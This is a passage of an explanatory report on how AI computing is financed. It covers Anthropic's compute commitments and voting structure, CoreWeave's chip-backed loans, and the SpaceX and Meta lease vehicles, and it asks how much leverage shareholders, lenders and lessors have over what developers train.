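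- **$782–807 billion.** The first public filing, in October, left the total blank, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains. Tom's Hardware added up the nine deals that Anthropic described, and MarketWatch reached the same upper figure. The sum mixes fixed minimums, upper limits and estimates.

The official $900.9 billion excludes another $150–175 billion that Anthropic expects to spend under agreements with no fixed amount, mainly for Google's TPU chips. Without such estimates, the Tom's Hardware list comes to about $637 billion, so at least $260 billion of the official total must come from agreements not on the list or from later increases.

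Souissi reports that $186.2 billion of the $900.9 billion is either cancellable by Anthropic or due only if certain conditions are met, so Anthropic may never have to pay it. The remaining $715 billion or so is firmer.

### How much is rented and how much is owned

Anthropic rents most of the computing in the deals it has described. Tom's Hardware's list divides roughly as follows.

| Arrangement | Suppliers | Amount |
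|---|---|---|
| Cloud services | Google, Amazon, Microsoft | At least $269 billion |
| Computing rented from other operators | SpaceX's AI unit, Nscale, Lambda | Up to $206 billion |
| Chips on five-year equipment leases | Broadcom | About $161 billion |
| Hardware supply | AMD | Probably over $20 billion |
| TPUs due in 2028–2031 | Google and others | $125–150 billion, estimated |

Of the $637 billion with a stated minimum or limit, about three quarters is for rented capacity and a quarter is for leased chips. Anthropic doesn't own the leased chips either. In the first $35 billion deal, they belong to a special-purpose vehicle. Only the AMD agreement looks as if it could involve buying chips outright.

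The leases move Anthropic closer to running its own clusters. Under a plan called Anthropic Direct, partners supply the land and power, and Anthropic leases the computing capacity. That should give it more control than a cloud account, but the partners also operate the data centers, so these sites only partly count as owned clusters.

Anthropic therefore still depends on companies that could stop supplying it. From early 2027, either SpaceX or Anthropic can end their agreement on 90 days' notice. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are in a more complicated position because each supplies Anthropic, owns some of its shares and sells competing AI models.

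Anthropic also depends on lenders it does not deal with directly. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its suppliers rely on outside financing to buy chips and build capacity, and that they may deliver less, later or at a higher price if that financing becomes unavailable. A lender could therefore slow Anthropic by refusing to finance one of its suppliers, even if Anthropic had plenty of cash.

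### What shareholders can block

Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors run the business and can normally order chips, sign a lease or train a new model without asking shareholders. Shareholders vote on directors, mergers and charter changes. They also vote on proposals from other shareholders, but these usually do not bind the board.

Shareholders can sometimes block a share sale. According to Souissi, Anthropic's private placement needed shareholder approval, which it must have received, since the sale closed on November 20. But existing shareholders had good reason to want the company to have more money.

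Anthropic's voting rules leave outside investors with even less influence. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his six co-founders together control a single Class F share with 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally. In those votes, they can win even if every other shareholder opposes them, and they can block any proposal. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Amodei also votes the shares of two charities.

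About 43 percent of the company's capital is Class N stock, which has no vote. Nvidia, Google and the other partners bought this class in the private placement. The public bought Class A stock, which carries votes. They paid $93.5 billion for 8.4 percent of the company and, if Class A shares split the remaining votes equally, about 7 percent of the votes.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, elects a majority of Anthropic's directors. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a Delaware trust dating from 2023, meant to ensure that Anthropic develops AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its special shares have almost no economic value, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company.

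The Trust could use its power for safety, since a board majority it chose could delay a dangerous model. Shareholders couldn't vote those directors out, whether they wanted faster growth or thought Anthropic was being reckless. The Trust's power doesn't come from providing money, so it gives funders no power of their own.

Investors may not want to press for safety anyway. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and Lucas Wyland Walter, a software entrepreneur, told Observer that Anthropic would have to show investors that safety was not "a reason for slower growth." This is only one person's view, but it suggests that some shareholders would push for more speed.

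The larger weakness of equity is that the company keeps the money. A shareholder who later objects to Anthropic's plans can sell the shares to someone else, but that sale takes no cash out of the company.

Falling share prices have not stopped the hyperscalers from building. After the third-quarter results, investors sold shares and the combined value of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell by almost $900 billion, according to Finance.ua. Amazon kept its plan to spend about $220 billion in 2026, and Alphabet still expected to spend significantly more in 2027.

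A low share price matters more when a company has to sell shares again. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the offering price, counting only shares already issued. Raising another $100 billion at that value would give the new investors about 8 percent of the company. If the price halved, raising the same amount would give them about 15 percent. That would hurt the existing owners, but they might still accept it.

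Investors also keep some power over money they have promised but not yet paid. Google could tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo. In April, Amazon promised $5 billion immediately and up to $20 billion more if Anthropic reached certain milestones, according to InterCapital. Investors could attach safety conditions in the same way.

Anthropic may not need new investors for some time. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused bank credit at the end of September, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. The November sale brings that to about $264 billion, not counting any spending since then, which is more than three times what its commitments require it to pay by September 2027.

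## How do loans secured on AI chips work?

In a typical loan against AI chips, a neocloud borrows money to buy chips that a customer has already agreed to rent, then repays the lenders from the customer's fees. The lenders also have a claim on the chips, but they rely mainly on the customer's promise to pay.

CoreWeave is the best example because it files its loan contracts with the SEC and is one of the largest borrowers in the business. It owed $25.15 billion at the end of March 2026, according to TheEnergyMag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread*. By August, it had three delayed-draw term loans (DDTLs) from that year, called DDTL 4.0, 5.0 and 5.5, worth $14.2 billion in total.

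### From the customer contract to the chips

Under CoreWeave's *Credit Agreement* (2026), the contract for DDTL 5.0, the borrower is a subsidiary, CoreWeave Financing DDTL V, which holds two customer contracts. CoreWeave signed one and transferred it to the subsidiary, which is itself a party to the other. The public copy omits the customers' names. Because the subsidiary holds the contracts, it receives the customers' fees, which makes the fees harder for CoreWeave's other creditors to reach. The subsidiary must also have at least one independent director, a common precaution against a parent putting a healthy subsidiary into bankruptcy for the parent's own reasons.

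The lenders promised up to $3.1 billion, which the subsidiary could draw in stages between May and the end of September 2026. It paid a fee of 0.5 percent a year on whatever it had not yet drawn. The loan could cover at most 71.42 percent of the cost of buying and installing the equipment, plus the deal's fees. Lenders call this percentage the advance rate. If the subsidiary drew the full $3.1 billion, it could buy about $4.3 billion of equipment, and CoreWeave would have to provide the other $1.2 billion.

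To draw money, the subsidiary gives five business days' notice. It sends the purchase orders for the servers and a calculation of how much the customer has contracted to pay to use them. The subsidiary must own the chips or be about to, and they must have arrived at or near the data center. The power must already be on in the rooms where the chips will run, and there must be contracts for enough electricity for the full term of the customer's contract. Insurance must be in place. For some draws, the customer must also confirm that it has accepted the servers, which it can do by email.

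Through these checks, lenders can learn who will use the chips, how many there are and where they are. Morgan Stanley, which administers the loan for the lenders, receives signed copies of the customer contracts and the data center leases. None of the published conditions for a draw concerns what the customer will compute.

### Who gets the customer's money

The customer pays into an account that the subsidiary controls from day to day. Under a separate agreement with the bank, the lenders' agent can take control of the account if things go wrong. Until then, the subsidiary must spend the money in a fixed order, called a cash waterfall:

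1. Running costs due within the next 60 days, including data center rent, electricity and insurance.
2. Fees and expenses of the banks and lawyers that administer the loan.
3. Interest.
4. Scheduled repayments of the loan.
5. A reserve big enough for three months of interest and one month of repayments.
6. A locked account, called a cash trap, if either side has breached a customer contract badly enough to allow termination.
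7. Other costs, including CoreWeave's fee for managing the subsidiary.
8. Payments to CoreWeave, if the subsidiary has met all its obligations.

The subsidiary pays its running costs before it pays the lenders because the customer would stop paying if the machines stopped. In the first step, CoreWeave can recover running costs it paid on the subsidiary's behalf, but it can't collect its management fee until the seventh. If the subsidiary is in default, any cash left at the end stays in a reserve account.

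DDTL 4.0 has a somewhat different cash trap, which also locks up spare cash when the project earns too little relative to its debt payments, according to TheEnergyMag's *From MinerFi to ComputeFi*, a close reading of that contract. Under either loan, the lenders can cut CoreWeave off from the cash while the chips keep running.

### What lenders can do after a breach

The main financial covenant is a minimum debt service coverage ratio. For DDTL 5.0, it compares three months of customer payments, after running costs, with the interest and principal due in those months. The ratio must be at least 1.35, so the subsidiary needs $135 left after running costs for every $100 due. The test starts only after the borrowing period ends, since new chips may not be earning anything before then. If the ratio is too low, CoreWeave can add its own cash to correct it.

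CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists the main events of default, including missed payments, broken covenants, default on certain other debts, a change of control, bankruptcy and certain "adverse events" affecting important contracts. Because of this last category, trouble with a customer contract can put the subsidiary in default, which shows how much the lenders depend on the customer.

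After a default, the lenders can demand immediate repayment of the whole loan (acceleration). The subsidiary owes an extra 2 percentage points of interest on overdue sums, and if the lenders accelerate the loan in the first three years, it also owes an early-repayment charge. The lenders have a first claim on nearly everything the subsidiary owns, so they could take the chips or disable them under the commercial code.

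The lenders have a better option, because CoreWeave also pledged all the shares in the subsidiary. Any share certificates come with signed, undated transfer forms. A lender that takes the shares gets the chips, the leases and the customer contracts together, and could sell the whole business while the customer keeps using the machines. Switching off the cluster would end the fees that repay the loan, so a lender interested only in its money would want the chips to keep running, whatever the customer was training on them.

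Many breaches never get that far, because lenders can agree to change the terms. BamSEC, a database of company filings, lists two amendments to a CoreWeave loan from May 2024, one of them titled "Limited Waiver and Second Amendment". CoreWeave's *Third Amendment to Credit Agreement* (2026), which the company and the consenting lenders signed in February 2025, changed the loan again, making three amendments in a little over nine months. The titles alone don't prove that CoreWeave was in trouble, but they suggest that lenders are often willing to renegotiate.

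### Can a lender change its mind?

A lender can refuse for any reason before it signs, but it has much less freedom afterwards. Under DDTL 5.0, each lender must provide its share of a draw within two business days of the due date, unless it can name a condition that the subsidiary has not met. A lender that declines without naming one, or publicly announces that it will, becomes a "defaulting lender". It loses some of its voting rights, and the subsidiary can ask for repayments due to that lender to go toward the money it withheld. The contract also provides for the subsidiary to collect on any court judgment it wins against the lender.

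Suppose that in July 2026 a lender had learned that one of the customers was training a model the lender considered dangerous. The lender could have refused to pay only if one of the loan's conditions had also been breached, for example because the customer had defaulted on its contract. Even then, lenders holding more than half of the loan could have waived the condition.

An unhappy lender could sell its share of the loan instead. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* describes DDTL 5.0 as the first loan of its kind that banks sold widely to investors, who can trade it among themselves. As with stock, a sale takes no money away from the borrower. The subsidiary can also escape a demanding lender by repaying early. In the first year it must compensate the lender for lost interest. In the second year the charge drops to 2 percent of the sum repaid, in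 the third to 1 percent, and after that there is no charge. If another lender will refinance the loan, the first one has little bargaining power left.

### Why one loan cost so much more than another

CoreWeave's three loans in 2026 financed similar equipment on very different terms.

| | DDTL 4.0 | DDTL 5.0 | DDTL 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed or closed | March | May | August |
| Size | $8.5 billion | $3.1 billion | $2.6 billion |
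| Customers | Reportedly Meta | Names withheld | Reportedly Anthropic, Jane Street and Hudson River Trading |
| Spread over SOFR | 2.25 points | 4.50 points | 5.50 points |
| CoreWeave's guarantee | Only for "bad acts" | Full | Full |
| Minimum coverage ratio | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Final repayment due | March 2032 | November 2031 | September 2031 |

The cheapest loan, DDTL 4.0, has the weakest guarantee from CoreWeave. CoreWeave (2026) reported to the SEC that it is liable for the loan only if it commits specified "bad acts". If the subsidiary runs out of money, the lenders generally cannot claim against CoreWeave, so the loan is close to non-recourse. The lenders still accepted half the spread of DDTL 5.0, for which CoreWeave is fully liable.

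The most likely explanation is that a long contract with CoreWeave's customer, Meta, is worth more to a lender than a full guarantee from CoreWeave. Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that Meta's contracts behind the loan were worth at least $19 billion, more than twice the amount borrowed. Meta pays for much of its own building out of profits, while CoreWeave lost $740 million in the first quarter of 2026, when interest took up about a quarter of its revenue.

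The credit ratings fit this explanation. Moody's rated DDTL 4.0 A3, three steps above the lowest investment-grade rating. Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised the lead banks, called it the first investment-grade loan secured on AI computing equipment and a customer contract. Blackstone's credit and insurance arm was the main investor, and other insurers joined it. Moody's rated DDTL 5.5 Ba2, two steps below investment grade, which means many of the same investors can't buy it.

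Meta's credit also let CoreWeave borrow more against each chip. The advance rate is 90 percent on DDTL 4.0, compared with 71.42 percent on DDTL 5.0. If CoreWeave drew the full $8.5 billion of DDTL 4.0, it could buy about $9.4 billion of equipment while contributing less than $1 billion itself. At Bernstein's estimate for Nvidia's B200, $9.4 billion would pay for the servers and networks of roughly 200,000 chips. CoreWeave would have to contribute more of its own money under DDTL 5.0, even though that loan is much smaller.

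The lenders still wanted evidence that each part of the project would earn money. TheEnergyMag found that new draws on DDTL 4.0 require a projected coverage ratio of about 1.20, slightly above the 1.15 that the subsidiary must later maintain. The contract requires the subsidiary to protect itself against changes in electricity prices and gives the lenders access to the sites that house the chips. At first the subsidiary could borrow only about $7.5 billion, and CoreWeave said the limit would rise to $8.5 billion as the equipment reached normal operation.

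Earlier loans had customer contracts that lasted until the final repayment. DDTL 5.5 runs for about five years, but CoreWeave (2026) says the customer contracts behind it average about three. When a contract ends, CoreWeave can renew it or rent the chips to someone else, within limits set by the loan agreement. The lenders accept the risk that neither will bring in enough money to repay the loan. CoreWeave presented this as a sign of confidence in the long-term value of Nvidia's chips, but it has an interest in investors sharing that confidence.

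Lenders charged for the extra risk. The banks first offered DDTL 5.5 to investors at 4.25 to 4.5 percentage points over SOFR and 99 cents on the dollar. TheEnergyMag, citing reports from people familiar with the sale, says the terms under discussion later moved to as much as 5.5 points and 97 cents. At 97 cents, CoreWeave would receive about $2.5 billion and owe $2.6 billion.

That change happened during the sale of a single loan, so the customers' credit cannot explain all the differences between CoreWeave's borrowing costs. Either investors had become warier of this kind of debt, or they thought the first interest rate was too low for three-year contracts. The higher rate was enough to attract them, and CoreWeave described the final sale as "meaningfully oversubscribed".

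### What a dearer loan costs

As a simplified example of how much these differences matter, suppose a borrower takes out a $1 billion loan and repays it in five equal yearly payments, each covering interest and part of the principal. With a benchmark rate of 3.75 percent, the total rate would be 6 percent with DDTL 4.0's spread and 9.25 percent with DDTL 5.5's.

| | 6 percent | 9.25 percent |
|---|---|---|
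| Yearly payment | $237 million | $259 million |
| Total interest over five years | $187 million | $294 million |
| Still owed after three years | $435 million | $454 million |

Total interest rises by more than half, but the yearly payment rises by only 9 percent, because most of each payment goes toward the principal, which is the same in both cases. In the first year of the higher-rate loan, about $93 million of the $259 million payment is interest. On Marlow's $8 billion loan, the higher rate would add about $170 million a year to annual costs of more than $2 billion. That increase would probably not stop a developer that expected to earn much more from its next model.

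The other terms of a loan can matter more than its price. A buyer of $1 billion of equipment has to put up $100 million of its own money at DDTL 4.0's advance rate and $286 million at DDTL 5.0's. The minimum coverage ratio also limits borrowing. The cheaper loan, with a minimum of 1.15, requires at least $273 million of net income a year, while the more expensive one, with a minimum of 1.35, requires at least $349 million, or 28 percent more. A project that cannot earn the required amount gets a smaller loan.

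The length of the loan matters most. If the lenders required full repayment within the three years of the customer contracts, the yearly payment at 9.25 percent would rise from $259 million to $397 million. By accepting the risk that customers won't renew, the lenders on DDTL 5.5 reduced CoreWeave's yearly payment far more than a one-point cut in the spread would have.

They also took on a real risk, because the borrower in the example still owes $454 million when the contracts end after three years. To cover the loan payments, the chips must then earn another $259 million a year after running costs. Suppose the project began with exactly the required $349 million of net income and has running costs of $100 million a year, which means it collected $449 million in fees. If new customers paid a fifth less, the fees would just cover the running costs and the loan payments. If they paid even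 less, CoreWeave would have to make up the difference under its guarantee.

If nobody rented the chips, the lenders could sell them. At DDTL 5.0's advance rate, the $1 billion loan would have helped buy about $1.4 billion of equipment. The lenders would recover the remaining debt if the equipment sold for about a third of its original price after three years, though the price would depend on how quickly newer chips had made the equipment obsolete. Actual loans may differ from this example. DDTL 5.0 has its own monthly payment schedule, and a faster schedule would leave less debt when the contracts end.

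A refusal to lend would affect the borrower much more than a higher rate. If lenders raise the rate from 6 to 9.25 percent, the borrower needs another $21 million a year, but if they all refuse, it needs $1 billion at once, from shareholders or its own cash. Threatening to charge dangerous developers more would therefore do little, but threatening to withhold the money could work if no other lender stepped in.

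### What could a developer without customers pledge?

CoreWeave's loans pay for chips that other companies rent, and the rental contracts are the best part of the collateral. A developer that keeps a cluster for its own training has no customer contract to offer, so its collateral is weaker.

Marlow could pledge the chips alone as collateral. In 2021, lenders made large loans against the specialized machines that mine bitcoin, expecting the machines to earn enough bitcoin to repay the debt. When the price of bitcoin fell in 2022, so did the machines' earnings and resale value, and TheEnergyMag argues that this double loss ended that kind of lending. The same could happen with AI chips, because a fall in demand for computing would probably reduce Marlow's income and the chips' resale value just when its lender needed to sell them. A cautious lender would advance much less than 90 percent,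 or refuse.

Marlow could also set up a subsidiary to own the chips and rent them from it under a long contract. The structure resembles CoreWeave's, except that Marlow would be both the owner and the only customer, so the rent would be only as reliable as Marlow's ability to pay. If Marlow ran out of money, the lender would have to find a new tenant for the whole cluster, which is easier with standard Nvidia chips in an ordinary data center than with a system built around one developer's needs.

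Renting out part of the cluster would give Marlow a real customer contract to pledge, but leave it less computing for its own use. The contract would need to be hard to cancel. Lenders like "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the customer pays for reserved capacity whether it uses it or not. The deal between SpaceX and Anthropic has a 90-day notice period, so a lender could not count on five years of rent from a similar contract.

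Marlow's sales of its own AI services would be harder to pledge, since customers can often leave at short notice. If those sales were large and growing, a bank might lend against the company as a whole, but the loan would then depend on Marlow's business and would not be secured on chips. Otherwise, Marlow would need a guarantee from a stronger company or investors willing to buy its shares.

A developer that cannot get such a loan can still rent chips that lenders have paid for. In July 2025, CoreWeave (2025) announced a $2.6 billion loan to buy and maintain equipment for a long-term agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI did not have to borrow that money, but CoreWeave runs the machines. Lenders prefer to finance chips that have a paying customer, which pushes developers with weaker credit toward cloud suppliers, which can close their accounts.

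## Who owns the chips when a special-purpose vehicle buys them?

A developer can operate chips itself without buying them by leasing them from a special-purpose vehicle. The vehicle holds legal title, while the developer installs the chips and decides what they compute. As long as the developer pays the rent, the vehicle's investors can do very little to stop it from using the chips as it chooses.

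### How a lease vehicle works

A lease vehicle raises equity and debt, as Marlow's did in the earlier example. The rent goes first to the lenders, and the shareholders get what remains.

Suppose Marlow leases $5 billion of chips from a vehicle that bought them with $3 billion of debt and $2 billion of equity. If Marlow went bankrupt before paying any rent and the chips sold for $3.5 billion, the lenders would be repaid in full and the vehicle's shareholders would lose $1.5 billion. Lenders therefore ask for more equity when they doubt the tenant will pay or expect the chips to lose value quickly.

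The leases behind xAI's and SpaceX's recent chip purchases are "triple-net", meaning the tenant also pays for insurance, taxes and maintenance. SpaceX's newest lease also has a "hell-or-high-water" clause, which, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*, requires SpaceX to pay for five years even if the chips break, become obsolete or lose money. Tom's Hardware compares the arrangement to aircraft leasing, in which a leasing company buys the jets and an airline flies them.

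The developer gets its chips without raising their full price up front, and another company owes the debt. The investors get a claim on particular machines and don't have to share it with the developer's other creditors. They also earn more interest than they would on the developer's ordinary bonds.

### From xAI's plan to Valor's leases

In October 2025, Bloomberg's *xAI to Raise $20 Billion After Nvidia and Others Boost Round* described a plan for a vehicle that would buy Nvidia chips and rent them to xAI for Colossus 2. Quartz's *Elon Musk’s xAI to raise $20 billion using special Nvidia-backed structure* reported that the rental would last five years and that the financing included about $7.5 billion of equity and up to $12.5 billion of debt. Valor, an investment firm, led the equity, which included about $2 billion from Nvidia. Apollo and Diameter, two firms that manage private credit,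 backed the debt. TechRepublic's *Musk’s xAI Reveals $20B AI Deal That Changes Everything* (2025) reported that the chips, rather than xAI's own assets, would secure this debt.

Valor then raised the money in stages through Valor Compute Infrastructure, a fund that buys chips and leases them out. Apollo's *VCI Asset Holdings 2* describes one stage, in February 2026, when a new vehicle bought $5.4 billion of chips with $3.5 billion of debt, which Apollo led, and $1.9 billion of equity, which Valor led. The debt pays 7.375 percent interest and is due in February 2031.

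SpaceX had acquired xAI that month and guaranteed the rent. Apollo credits the guarantee with supporting an investment-grade rating. The guarantee was valuable because xAI had been a weak borrower, which had issued secured notes at 12.5 percent before the merger.

SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a version of the prospectus for its share offering, lists three Valor leases with total payments of $20.2 billion. That total is rent, which includes the investors' return, whereas the $20 billion in the 2025 reports was money that xAI hoped to raise. By the end of April 2026, SpaceX's subsidiaries had paid $2.8 billion of the rent.

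Judging by the vehicle's name and the dates, the second lease is probably the one Apollo describes. Its payments total $6.6 billion for chips that cost $5.4 billion. If SpaceX pays in equal monthly installments over five years, the rent alone would cover the full price plus a return of about 8.4 percent a year. Whoever keeps the chips at the end would also get any resale value.

SpaceX's accounts treat these leases as loans. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk's best friend could make more than $100 billion*, reports that the auditor, PwC, classified them as a "failed sale leaseback", a sale leaseback being a deal in which a company sells equipment and rents it back. PwC concluded that xAI's subsidiary had kept effective control of the chips, so Valor was in substance a lender with the chips as collateral. SpaceX therefore had to record the debt. Pau and Weinberg (2026), in *SpaceX Debt Jumped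 to $23 Billion Last Year*, put it at $4.5 billion at the end of 2025, and Roytburg reports that it had reached about $9 billion by May.

Apollo says the vehicle bought its chips directly from the manufacturer. The deal can still be described accurately as a sale by xAI, because accounting rules can treat a tenant as the seller if it controlled the equipment before the new owner did. The vehicle can therefore hold legal title while the tenant's accounts show the chips as its own.

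Valor also has close ties to its tenant. Its founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board. Entities affiliated with Valor held about 503 million SpaceX shares in May 2026, worth some $68 billion at the June offering price of $135, or more than 30 times the equity in the February vehicle. A landlord in that position would lose far more from a fall in SpaceX's share price than it could gain by taking back the chips. Robert Willens, an accounting expert at Columbia Business School, told Roytburg that the rent could be a "disguised dividend" to Gracias if unrelated parties would not have agreed to the same terms.

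### SpaceX's $44 billion lease

On October 24, 2026, SpaceX committed to lease a much larger batch of chips, Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation, from an entity that Apollo manages. The chips are due in the first half of 2027. Each delivery starts its own lease of five to five and a quarter years, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Strikes $40B GPU Financing Deal With Apollo*, and SpaceX expected to repay about $40 billion of principal in total.

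SpaceX also prepays $7 billion on the lease. Fakti.bg, a Bulgarian news site relaying Bloomberg and Reuters, reports that this prepayment and the borrowed money would buy about $47.3 billion of equipment. SpaceX thus pays for the first 15 percent itself, whereas outside shareholders covered 35 percent in Valor's February vehicle.

Apollo and Goldman Sachs announced on November 20 that they had enlarged the deal because of demand and priced about $44 billion of senior and subordinated notes, CNA reported. Subordinated notes are repaid after senior ones if money runs short. The reports detail three classes of notes, totaling about $32 billion.

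| Class of notes | Amount | Reported yield | Final maturity | Moody's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-2, senior | $4.4 billion | 7.66 percent | April 2031 | A3 |
| A-3, senior | $25.2 billion | 8.26 percent | April 2033 | A3 |
| B, subordinated | $2.6 billion | 8.36 or 8.76 percent | April 2033 | Baa1 (preliminary) |

TechRadar's *SpaceX secures $44 billion funding deal* calls the senior notes "A2" and "A3", which could easily be mistaken for Moody's ratings. According to *SpaceX Anleihe* (2026), a German guide to the notes, they are classes A-2 and A-3, and Moody's rated both A3. TechRadar gives a rate of 8.36 percent for class B, while the German guide gives 8.759 percent, exactly half a point above class A-3. The higher rate seems more likely, since class B is riskier.

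Most of the remaining $12 billion is probably a bank loan, which Fakti.bg put at $8.3 billion before the sale, with smaller junior classes making up the rest.

Saturn Funding Trust issues the notes. It passes the money to another entity, which buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX, according to UA.News' *SpaceX raises $44B for Nvidia chips through SPV* (2026). A representative of KBRA, a rating agency, said the debt itself should stay off SpaceX's balance sheet. SpaceX will still have to record liabilities for the leases once they begin.

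The notes have a better rating than SpaceX, which Moody's rated Baa1, one step below A3, in June, according to CNA's *SpaceX gets investment-grade ratings with stable outlook from top agencies*. The rating agencies based the higher grade partly on the hell-or-high-water terms, according to El Cronista's *El sueño espacial de Musk choca con sus prestamistas*, a Spanish-language version of a Financial Times report. Moody's also stressed that investors depend on SpaceX alone to pay the rent.

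SpaceX nevertheless paid more than it does on its own bonds. El Cronista put the yield on SpaceX's debt due in 2031 at about 7.2 percent on the day of the sale, roughly one percentage point below the class A-3 notes. On $25.2 billion, the difference costs about $270 million in the first year. Part of it arose because the product was new and complicated and the market was nervous. Davis Hebert of CreditSights, a research firm, thought the sellers had set a generous rate to attract traditional bond investors. Bret Johnsen, SpaceX's chief financial officer, said that the lease diversified the company's funding and that its AI infrastructure was paying for itself in less than a year. If he was right, the extra interest would hardly matter, although he had reason to sound confident.

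### Why private credit funds and insurers want the notes

Banks provide only part of the money in these deals. They fund themselves largely with deposits, which customers can withdraw, and American rules limit how much they may lend to one borrower. A life insurer collects premiums now and may pay claims decades later, so it can hold a long bond to maturity. A lease vehicle can offer insurers the investment-grade debt they prefer, with an extra percentage point of yield. Grant Nachman of Shorecliff Asset Management expected the SpaceX notes to appeal to insurers for this reason.

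Private credit managers earn money at several stages. An Apollo partner described the firm's role in the SpaceX deal as "origination, structuring, syndication and principal investing", meaning it found the deal, designed it, sold parts to others and invested its own money. These managers can also commit large sums before a public sale begins. Investors had committed to more than $19 billion of the SpaceX notes before the day of the sale, including $4 billion from the bond manager Pimco.

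The design of the notes further widened the group of buyers. Világgazdaság's *A SpaceX 44 milliárd dolláros chipügylete mintát adhat az egész AI-iparnak* (2026), a Hungarian newspaper's account of Bloomberg's reporting, explains that the notes carry the same kind of identification codes as ordinary corporate bonds and that large institutions could trade them immediately. Insurers, pension funds, asset managers and structured credit specialists took part. Investors offered to buy more notes than were available, so one investor's refusal would have mattered little.

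Investors in the SpaceX deal also had less time than usual to refuse, because they handed over the whole amount at the start. In the $35 billion deal for Anthropic's chips, investors committed their money privately and were to pay it out as the equipment became available. The SpaceX investors' cash sits in a separate account, where the vehicle can invest it in short-term assets such as Treasury bills until the chips arrive. An investor who becomes alarmed about SpaceX's AI in early 2027 will be able to sell the notes but will have no payment left to withhold.

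### Who loses if the chips lose value?

Fakti.bg reports that SpaceX does not guarantee the chips' residual value and concludes that lenders and investors take on part of the risk. The rent formula suggests that this risk is small unless SpaceX stops paying. *SpaceX Anleihe* reports that each payment covers 5 percent of the financed cost plus interest on the remaining balance, and Tom's Hardware says that SpaceX pays quarterly. Twenty payments repay the full financed cost in five years, so the investors do not need to sell the chips to get their money back.

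If SpaceX defaulted, the resale price would matter a great deal. The table uses the $40.3 billion left after the prepayment and assumes all the equipment arrives at the same time.

| When SpaceX stops paying | Still owed | Sale price needed to repay it, as a share of the original cost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first payment | $40.3 billion | 85 percent |
| After one year | $32.2 billion | 68 percent |
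| After two years | $24.2 billion | 51 percent |
| After three years | $16.1 billion | 34 percent |
| After four years | $8.1 billion | 17 percent |

These figures are from before Apollo and Goldman Sachs enlarged the deal. If the extra borrowing did not buy extra equipment, the sale would have to bring in about 10% more in every row.

Meta divided the risk differently for its Hyperion data center in Louisiana. In 2025, Blue Owl, an investment firm, paid about $3 billion for 80 percent of a joint venture that owns the site, and Meta kept the other 20 percent. The vehicle then sold $27 billion of bonds due in 2049, including $18 billion to Pimco, according to Mint's *Three AI megadeals are breaking new ground on Wall Street*. Pimco therefore supplied two thirds of the debt and, had it refused, would have been much harder to replace than any single buyer of SpaceX's notes.

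Meta can leave the lease every four years, which keeps the full rent from counting as a long-term liability on its balance sheet. In return, Meta guarantees the value of the site if it leaves. Blue Owl would sell the data center and repay the bondholders before itself. If the sale did not cover the bonds plus Blue Owl's investment and a modest profit, Meta would pay the difference. For example, if the bondholders were owed $20 billion, Blue Owl was entitled to $4 billion and the site sold for $15 billion, Meta would owe $9 billion.

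On these terms, Meta guarantees the whole shortfall in the site's residual value, but only if it leaves.

| | SpaceX's 2026 lease | Meta's Hyperion lease |
|---|---|---|
| What the vehicle pays for | Chips and related equipment | A data center |
| Can the tenant leave early? | No | Yes, every four years |
| Does the tenant guarantee the resale value? | No | Yes, if it leaves |
| Main debt's interest rate | 8.26 percent | 6.58 percent |
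| Tenant's own comparable bonds | About 7.2 percent | 5.5 percent |

Both tenants pay about one percentage point more in interest than they would on their own bonds, and both sets of investors rely mainly on the tenant's credit.

### What can the title holder do?

The vehicle's rights depend on its contract with the tenant. Equipment leases usually let the owner inspect the machines to check that they are in the agreed place, insured and in working order. An inspector can do this by counting racks and reading serial numbers, without learning which model the chips are training.

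The owner can also restrict how the tenant uses the equipment, and SpaceX's lenders tried to do so. Elon Musk wants to put AI data centers in orbit. SpaceX said it would use these chips on Earth, but the lenders sought a clause forbidding it to launch them, because they could not recover and sell chips in space after a default. UA.News' *SpaceX creditors sought ban on launching pledged chips into space* reports that it is unclear whether the final contract includes the ban. The episode shows that lenders will ask a powerful customer to limit its plans to protect their collateral, whether that collateral is chips or something else.

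Landlords seem to care less about who does the computing. According to KBRA, the leases behind $14 billion of notes for a data center project in Michigan let the tenant sublet, but the tenant needs the landlord's consent if the new occupant is an affiliate of the landlord. KBRA counted several features in the notes' favor, including protections for the rent such as a fixed start date, few chances for the tenant to reduce it and limited rights to end the lease.

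An owner normally cannot end a lease just because it dislikes what the tenant is doing. Leases commonly promise the tenant undisturbed use of the equipment unless the tenant defaults. Like CoreWeave's lenders, the owner also has little reason to cut off its own income. Once all of SpaceX's chips are in service, the first full quarterly payment will be about $2.8 billion, including principal and interest. If the vehicle's managers gave that up over a safety concern, the noteholders would lose money and might sue.

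SpaceX's lenders have also excused breaches, as CoreWeave's did. In March 2026, when SpaceX took out a $20 billion bridge loan, the banks behind its separate credit line waived "certain specified defaults" and changed the terms to fit the new loan.

### How hard is it to take back installed chips?

Unlike a cloud company, which can suspend an account from its own offices, the owner of leased chips has to reach machines inside a guarded building whose staff work for the tenant. Moody's expects SpaceX to put most of the new chips in American data centers that SpaceX owns, controls and operates. Valor's arrangements with xAI include access agreements as well as leases, and such agreements generally allow an equipment owner to enter the building. But if the tenant's guards refused entry, the owner would probably need a court order.

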